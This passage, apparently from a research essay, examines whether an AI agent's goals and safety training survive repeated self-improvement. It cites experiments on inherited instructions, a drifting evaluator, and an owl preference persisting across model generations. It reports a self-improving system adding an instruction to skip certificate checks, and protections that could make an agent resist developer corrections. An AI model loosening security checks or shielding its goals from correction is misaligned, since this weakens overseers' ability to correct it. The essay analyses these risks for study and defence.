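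Changes to how a system improves itself can also outlast their cause. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a working agent and its own method for improving that agent. Some of the test tasks used websites with self-signed security certificates, so the system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code, even after further improvement on clean tasks. The experiment involved instructions rather than goals, but a loosened penalty could persist in the same way.

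Protection that the agent couldn't edit could also block corrections. If developers corrected a mistaken goal in one round but left the old anchor in place, a pull of 10% each round would undo 65% of the correction over the next ten rounds. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving some capacity for corrections, such as a part of an adapter that ordinary training can't use. They also want audits to apply a few corrections and measure how much the agent changes.

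Their evidence that self-improvement makes correction harder is weak. In a small synthetic test, a model that trained past a set limit had almost the same accuracy as one that stopped there. The same corrective training then raised its accuracy by 0.0044 and that of the model that stopped by 0.0050. This difference is less than a fifth of the reported spread in either figure.

### Testing versions and discarding failures

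There are still good reasons to think some goals could last. A few hundred stored examples were enough to preserve refusals through one to three rounds, and a similar number might protect a goal that shows up consistently across many situations. Unlike a person, an agent can also save a copy of itself, test a changed version and go back to the copy if the test fails.

Testing could greatly improve the goal's chance of surviving. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempted update has a 10% chance of permanently damaging the goal. Without testing, the goal would almost certainly not survive 100 updates. If a test catches 90% of the damaged versions and never rejects a sound one, about 1.1% of accepted versions are newly damaged, and the goal has a 33% chance of surviving 100 accepted updates. If the test catches 99%, the chance is about 89%.

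These figures assume that each damaged version has the same independent chance of being caught, but a test that never covers payments would miss damage there every time. Keeping the best-scoring of many candidates could also favour versions that pass for the wrong reasons. The test also has to stay independent of the agent. Pu and colleagues cite a study in which an evaluator developed alongside the skills it judged. When the researchers removed its fixed reference points, one of its measures began to pass almost everything.

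Comparing each new version with the first catches slow drift better than comparing it with the previous one. Kaplan's method can detect shifts of a few percentage points, so it would miss a loss of 0.1% in any one round. After 100 such rounds, the loss relative to the first version would be nearly 10%, which the method could detect. By then the agent might have to discard many rounds of learning to recover.

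Some systems already select versions in this way. Pu and colleagues describe ReSI, which accepts the candidate with the largest safety gain among those that still follow instructions and help with harmless requests well enough compared with the initial model. Each of the four models tested went through only one to three accepted rounds.

Developers could use the same methods to keep safety training in place, and they have some advantages over an agent acting alone. They can keep the original model, the stored examples and the tests where the agent can't change them, which would remove the agent's control over the protection. They can also update the anchor when they find a mistake in it. They would still have to work out what to measure.

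### The missing experiment

No published study from 2026 appears to have followed a trained trait through ten or more protected rounds of weight updates. Pu and colleagues call it an open question how alignment requirements hold up when systems revise and reuse their improvement methods over longer sequences. Guo and colleagues also say that sequences of five or more rounds need more rigorous study.

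The closest experiment on a trained preference ran for ten generations with no method to protect it. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls. Each copy then generated number sequences, and a filter removed any output that contained words. A fresh copy of the original model trained on the remaining sequences and generated its own, and the next copy then trained on those.

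The first models mentioned owls in every answer when asked to choose an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth, so after the first drop each generation kept about 90% of the previous rate on average. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Without the default system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls either, but its internal activity still shifted in the direction associated with the preference.

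The trait therefore lasted surprisingly long in data that never mentioned it, and a test of behaviour alone could have missed it. But the researchers chose two of the three starting models because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter, so the rates may not be typical. Each generation began from the original weights, while an agent that retrained itself would carry all its earlier changes forward. A liking for owls is also much simpler to preserve than a goal.

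A direct test would start by training one model to pursue a goal that affects many kinds of decision, such as preventing fraud. Copies of the model would then go through at least ten rounds of unrelated training, and preferably 100, with separate runs for each of the four methods and for no protection. Where a method anchors the model to an earlier version, some runs would use the first version and others the most recent one. After each round, researchers would measure how well the model pursued the goal in situations absent from the protected data, with reasoning on and off. They would also check whether it was still learning and still accepted corrections. In further runs, the model would choose its own training data and could change its protection settings.

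Training a small model over many rounds need not take prohibitively long. Three rounds of SafeAnchor took Guo and colleagues just under eight hours on two A100 processors. At that rate, each run would take about 26 hours for ten rounds or 11 days for 100, not counting the additional tests. Writing tests that distinguish the goal from the behaviour it usually produces would probably be harder than running the training.
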